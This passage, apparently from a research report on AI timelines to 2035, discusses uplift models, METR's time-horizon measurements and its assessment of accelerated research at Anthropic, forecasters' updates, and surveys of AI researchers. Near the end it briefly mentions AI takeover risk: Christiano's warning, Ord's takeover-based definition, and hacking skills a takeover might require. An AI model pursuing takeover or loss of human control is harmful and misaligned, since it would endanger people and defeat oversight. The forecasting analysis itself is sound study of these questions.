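D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

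| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of Automated Coder | Doublings | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
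| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.25 | 42 months | February 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it and depends only logarithmically on the other two inputs. Cutting today's extra speed from 100% to 20% (an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x) adds a year to the wait, while doubling the doubling time adds 21 months. With an uplift of 2x today, the Automated Coder arrives before 2035 if the doubling time is less than about two years. With an uplift of 1.2x, the doubling time must be less than about 15 months.

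There is little evidence for the doubling time. It comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to around three and a half months because the newest model in the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that progress was slower. He thinks the employees probably exaggerate, but that this matters little unless the exaggeration is growing. That is only partly true, because the first figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it has a large effect on the estimated growth. If the real uplift at the start was 1.5x, the gain grew only sixfold.

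A simpler METR model by Thomas Kwa gives some reason to expect exponential growth. It assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly and leaves the rest to humans. The work then takes 1 − f of the original time, so uplift is 1 / (1 − f), which is 2x at 50% automation and 20x at 95%. Uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, which makes this ratio proportional to a power of effective compute. So as long as effective compute grows exponentially, uplift minus 1 does too.

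Kwa's inputs also imply a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, before any acceleration from feedback. He assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The doubling time varies with how readily this growth turns into automation, for which he gives a range. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end, although Kwa's tasks cover all of AI research, not just coding. A doubling time of 9 months would put the Automated Coder in late 2029.

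With feedback included, Kwa's median year for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and in most of his simulations research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down or progress hits a wall, by which he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI models, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and took many of its inputs from other forecasters, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model is not independent confirmation. It does show that a model with eight inputs can reach the same conclusion as one with 33.

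### The forecasts of August 2026

The three forecasters each adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

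With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that it does not arrive by January 2035. Besides unknown errors, he was concerned that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would limit its usefulness. Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the previous model, giving 2030 when it predicted December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. Kokotajlo's forecasts stay close to the model's.

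The three medians are within 26 months of each other, but the dates for 90% probability span 40 years. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the whole approach is to fail.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their timelines during the year, whereas Halstead was giving his first forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. In August both moved their dates slightly earlier again.

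Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some forecasters ignored these possibilities, so the earlier figures are ambiguous. Converting a current figure into an unconditional one requires two more probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, and a 40% chance that the Automated Coder would still arrive before 2035 if one occurred. Halstead's 80% then becomes 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%. The 30% and 40% are invented, and the model can't estimate them because they depend on politics and company strategy.

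The Automated Coder is also only a step toward transformative AI, so the probability of transformative AI before 2035 must be lower still.

### Do the models fit the evidence?

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist. It examines the model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. That model gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, even if it started at a nanosecond in 2025.

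titotal also ran the model backwards, and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of its own forecasters believed that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by only 3–30%. And with just 11 data points, very different curves fit equally well. titotal drew two with three adjustable inputs each, one of which reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reaches only a few months.

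Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them, but defended the overall approach. Data do not yet exist to test every part of such a model, and they argued that leaving out the untested parts would mean ignoring factors that obviously matter. They called theirs the least bad model available. Lifland added that even without the disputed curve, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was above 10%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

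Giving most weight to uplift addresses part of this criticism, because the result then depends less on how the time-horizon curve bends. It doesn't address the demand for testing. Kwa doubts that anyone can usefully test even his small model against the years before 2026, because he is mainly modelling the effect of AI automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025.

The AI Futures Project's revision of its own model in December 2025 is the best indication of how wrong these models can be. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and the group attributed this more to better modelling than to new evidence. The old model left out the growing difficulty of improving software and the computing power that experiments need, and a bug in it exaggerated how much early AI systems speed up research. A five-year error in the same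 direction today would move Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to late 2032, and Lifland's to January 2035.

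## Measurements of AI progress and how forecasters updated on them

The August 2026 forecasts were out of date in less than three months. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by at least a year. Tests of AI on ordinary professional work published the same month had much less dramatic results, so the right estimate for 2035 depends on how much weight each kind of measurement deserves.

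### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR arrives at a time horizon. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do more than a hundred software tasks, and uses the average of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is

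P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a task that takes people two hours, it usually does so much faster. Its chance of success also varies across such tasks instead of being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

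In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

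However, the 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take a human. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

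Even a precisely measured time horizon would overstate what AI can do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares a two-hour task to work that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might finish it sooner. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

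In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Judgement lagged behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and this is much harder to do for a skill like choosing a research direction.

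### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

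Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

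Adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the recent acceleration would look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace. However, Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less plausible.

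METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

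Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. This matters for forecasts because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

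METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one. Anthropic said in its August report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. However, even the redacted evidence was not decisive, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

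### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their exponential growth rates, c for training compute and s for software, add. If c stays the same, doubling the total rate s + c requires software to grow at 2(s + c) − c, or 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, which is right if training compute used to grow between half as fast as software and equally fast. The growth rates in Thomas Kwa's model give 2.6. Because the size of the speed-up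 and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra goes on to use a range of 2 to 3.

This step also assumes that each one-point gain on the capabilities index requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. If a point now requires a smaller increase than it used to, software progress may have sped up less than this step implies.

Improving software also requires experiments, and AI has not given researchers more chips to run them on. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles output, so a software speed-up of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The table applies the same two steps to other estimates of the overall speed-up due to AI, using Kwa's growth rates.

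| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.7x | 2.1x | 4.5x |
| 2x | 2.6x | 6.7x |
| 3x | 4.2x | 18x |

The result is very sensitive to the initial measurement, and also sensitive to the choice of equal weights. An overall speed-up of 2x requires an uplift of about 4x if labour has two thirds of the weight, and about 17x if it has one third.

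In the last step, Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9x to around 10x. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the same rate of progress takes more labour. The case for adjusting upward is convincing, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement, and Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. A tenfold uplift would mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to each other, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many staff.

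Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in October, estimating in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly considered this very loose evidence. In an earlier survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that people reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when Anthropic's reported figure was 4x, called a true uplift of that size very unlikely.

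The amount of code people write gives another estimate of uplift. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers if the code is as good and concise as before, although others at METR disagree. An uplift between 2x and 10x would fit most of this evidence. The simple uplift calculation from August started at 2x and reached the Automated Coder at 20x, so a present uplift of 10x would leave about one doubling to go.

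### How the forecasters updated

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

They then kept the model and its inputs unchanged but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May made the date later, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly.

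Several simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. The forecasters also extrapolated from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got late 2027. Extrapolating from employees' estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because nearly all these methods use data from one company over roughly one year.

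Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

There are two reasons to discount the filtered simulations. One is that filtering treats the speed-up of 1.7x as known, when a surprising result from an imprecise measurement may simply be wrong. Suppose METR would report such an acceleration 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not (both figures are invented). Someone who began at 4% should then believe in it with a probability of

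(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the answer is 56%. But the forecasters had reason to distrust their 4%, because according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

The other reason is that in the typical surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste than the public ones METR tested, but if they don't, these simulations reproduce the acceleration for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

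Mowshowitz thinks they have gone somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR should have listened to the AI companies months earlier. Paul Christiano warned in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover could happen within 6–12 months. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

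### AI on real work

The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests of AI on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, written for Epoch AI, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short at real work, and the public part of METR's case for acceleration depends on a similar index. Epoch's test covers one employer's tasks at a single point in time, so it shows a gap but not whether the gap is closing.

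In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI published new data from its own research. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded 79% of the time when checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

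*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares such data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, they would reach any given length 20 months later with a doubling time of four months, or about three years later with a doubling time of seven. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short time over which to judge a trend, and the comparison relies on extrapolated horizons because METR's older tasks could not measure the newest models.

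### Slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI may take a long time to change the economy. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Diffusion depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and that he called for much more work of that kind.

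Sales have grown far faster than this comparison suggests. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This growth suggests that customers find the products useful. But a few intensive users can account for a lot of the revenue. Some of OpenAI's own researchers, for example, use up to $23,000 worth of computing power a day on coding agents. Revenue can therefore grow quickly before most businesses have reorganised their work, which is the slow part of diffusion.

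The argument applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model before announcing it and don't need permission from customers or regulators to do so. An AI could therefore automate AI research while hospitals and law firms were still deciding how to use earlier models.

### What the measurements imply for 2035

The table gives a rough reading of this evidence for each event, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

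| Event before 2035 | If METR and the November forecasts are right | If tests on real work are the better guide | If diffusion takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Very likely | Depends on how fast horizons grow | Little changes |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Likely | Less likely, because judgement lags | Little changes |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Likely, if companies sell it | Less likely | Somewhat less likely |
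| AI that could take over and has doubled technological progress (Ord) | Likely, but not certain | Unlikely unless progress speeds up | Unlikely |

For the first two events, whether METR's figure should be 1.4 or 2 affects forecasts for 2027 much more than forecasts for 2035. A forecaster at the low end of the November range gives a 35% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If the chance in each of the following seven years is only 10%, given that it hasn't already arrived, the probability before 2035 is still 1 − 0.65 × 0.9⁷, or 69%.

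The data from real work leave more room for doubt. If OpenAI's agents now have a 50% horizon of about three hours, that horizon must double a little over nine times to reach tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or a working year. It would get there around the end of 2029 with a doubling time of four months, in 2032 with seven months and in 2036 with twelve. Getting there before 2035 would require a doubling time of about ten months or less. A year-long horizon is an arbitrary threshold for replacing researchers, and agents would still fail at half of their attempts. But the calculation shows why slow growth in real-work horizons would be a much better argument against transformative AI arriving before 2035 than a large gap today.

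The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so weak judgement in even a few of them would delay AGI. Epoch's results are especially relevant because they come from the kind of office work this definition covers.

Diffusion matters most for Ord's "and" definition, under which technological progress must already have doubled. METR's assessment does not show such a doubling, since doubling the speed of AI development at one company leaves medicine and manufacturing much as they were. AI that beats top experts would have more than six years before 2035 to speed up the rest of science if it arrived in 2028, but only two or three if it arrived in 2032. Ord's looser "or" definition avoids this delay, since the ability to take over is enough. AI has also improved fastest on tasks with clear tests of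 success, which include some of the skills a takeover might require, such as breaking into computer systems.

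## Surveys of AI researchers, and how wording changes the answers

Another way to estimate both probabilities is to ask people who work on AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Her team often worded the same question differently for different people, and this sometimes changed the answer by decades.

### The 2023 survey

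Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT and before the progress described in the previous section. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. This was about 20,000 people, and 15% took part.

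The main question about timing was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and exempts only tasks like jury service, where being human is an advantage. Respondents were told to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them.

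Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The resulting curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used curves that pass through all three points and found that the overall result hardly changed.

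The choice of average matters more. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The survey data are often this lopsided. On some questions about the end of this century, many respondents give answers close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so an average in between matches almost nobody's answer.

### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues asked another random group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. That group's 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task.

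These answers come close to contradicting each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In any given year, the probability for occupations should be at least as high as the probability for tasks. Yet for 2047 the averages are 50% for tasks and less than 20% for occupations. Someone who held both views could buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if machines can do every task by 2047, and sell a $1 ticket on occupations for 20 cents. They would lose at least 30 cents, because whenever the first ticket paid out, they would owe $1 on the second.

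Each respondent saw only one version, so no single respondent made this mistake. But random groups this large (1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations) should hold similar views, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differ by 69 years. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which could make their dates somewhat earlier. The other group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate, they may have given later dates for all jobs. People may also feel that a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong. None of these differences obviously justifies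 such a large gap.

Wording has a large effect on the probability before 2035. By Adamczewski's figures, the original curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, which puts it a little under 30% at the start of 2035. The curve for occupations does not reach 10% until 2037.

Adamczewski combines the two questions with equal weight and takes medians, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Even then, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% for 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Combining the questions prevents people from picking the answer they like, but the two sets of answers still conflict. Adamczewski also has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here. Of 20 articles he looked at that cite the survey, seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. Readers who have heard that "AI researchers expect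 human-level AI by 2047" have usually heard the answer to only one of the two questions.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The team also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got fixed numbers of years and gave a probability for each. On the question about tasks, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. The table shows the median raw answers from Adamczewski's analysis.

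| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all tasks typically said 20, but those asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years typically said 30%.

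The ten-year row is closest to the question of arrival before 2035, because it runs to October 2033. The median answer for occupations was 0%, so at least half of the people asked about them gave no chance at all. Most of them probably meant that the chance was negligible, since no later evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. The mean answers were 18% for tasks and 6% for occupations.

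### How good or bad the outcome would be

Grace and colleagues then asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. That figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of a good outcome. Someone who gives 40% to good outcomes, 35% to neutral ones and 25% to bad ones is part of the 68%.

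Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome (the survey's example was human extinction). Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 10%, down from 20% in 2016. This is the survey's closest category to a near-best future, but its example, rapid growth in human flourishing, is a lower bar.

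Respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if the machines exist | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
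| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so the third row should not be higher than the second. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% makes the inconsistency look larger than it is. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median moves to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more, and the share who did so differs by only four percentage points between the two rows.

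These answers are better read as estimates of existential catastrophe, whose absence is the lower standard for a good outcome, than of extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. The answers also don't apply specifically to arrival before 2035, since many respondents expected these machines much later.

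### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from surveys of college graduates rather than AI researchers. In 2023 Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

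The estimate for any cause fell 750,000-fold. The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Examples of very rare events may have lowered the answers, but a percentage scale may equally have raised the first ones, because people mostly use percentages for things that might well happen. An employee of the Institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

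If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their 5% means very little. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the rest. This is a good argument that most respondents did not mean one in a million, but a weaker one that they meant 5% rather than 1%. The only way to find out is to give AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

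### Who answers

Since 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part, the result could also reflect who chose to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano suggested a way to judge the possible size of this bias. Suppose that worried researchers are r times as likely to answer as the others, and that they make up a share s of those who do. Their share of all researchers is then

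s / (s + r(1 − s))

If 40% of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are 3 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is 18%, close to the 20% in Christiano's example. The median is more sensitive to this kind of bias. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about half of all researchers, and any larger bias would take the median below 5%.

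AI Impacts tried to avoid recruiting mainly people worried about AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid respondents $50 so that people with no special interest would reply too. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so the questions about extinction did not drive many away. The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few of them can have joined because of a strong concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5%.

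This makes a threefold bias very unlikely. A 1.4-fold bias is harder to exclude, because groups differ for many reasons in how readily they answer surveys. Women, for example, replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they expected the machines sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate biases the results towards later dates and lower risks.

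Surveys of AI researchers can also be skewed by who chooses to enter the field, which even a 100% response rate would not fix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expected little progress in AI would probably have chosen another career.

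About 1,000 respondents, or 38%, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if every researcher who didn't respond was completely unworried, this group would still be about 5% of everyone contacted. At least some people who work on AI therefore take such risks seriously, whatever the right figure for the risk may be.

Self-selected groups give very different answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a slightly reworded version of one of the extinction questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The changed wording and the passage of more than two years may explain part of the difference from 5%, but people who go to an event about AI risk are not a random sample.

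### AI safety leaders in 2026

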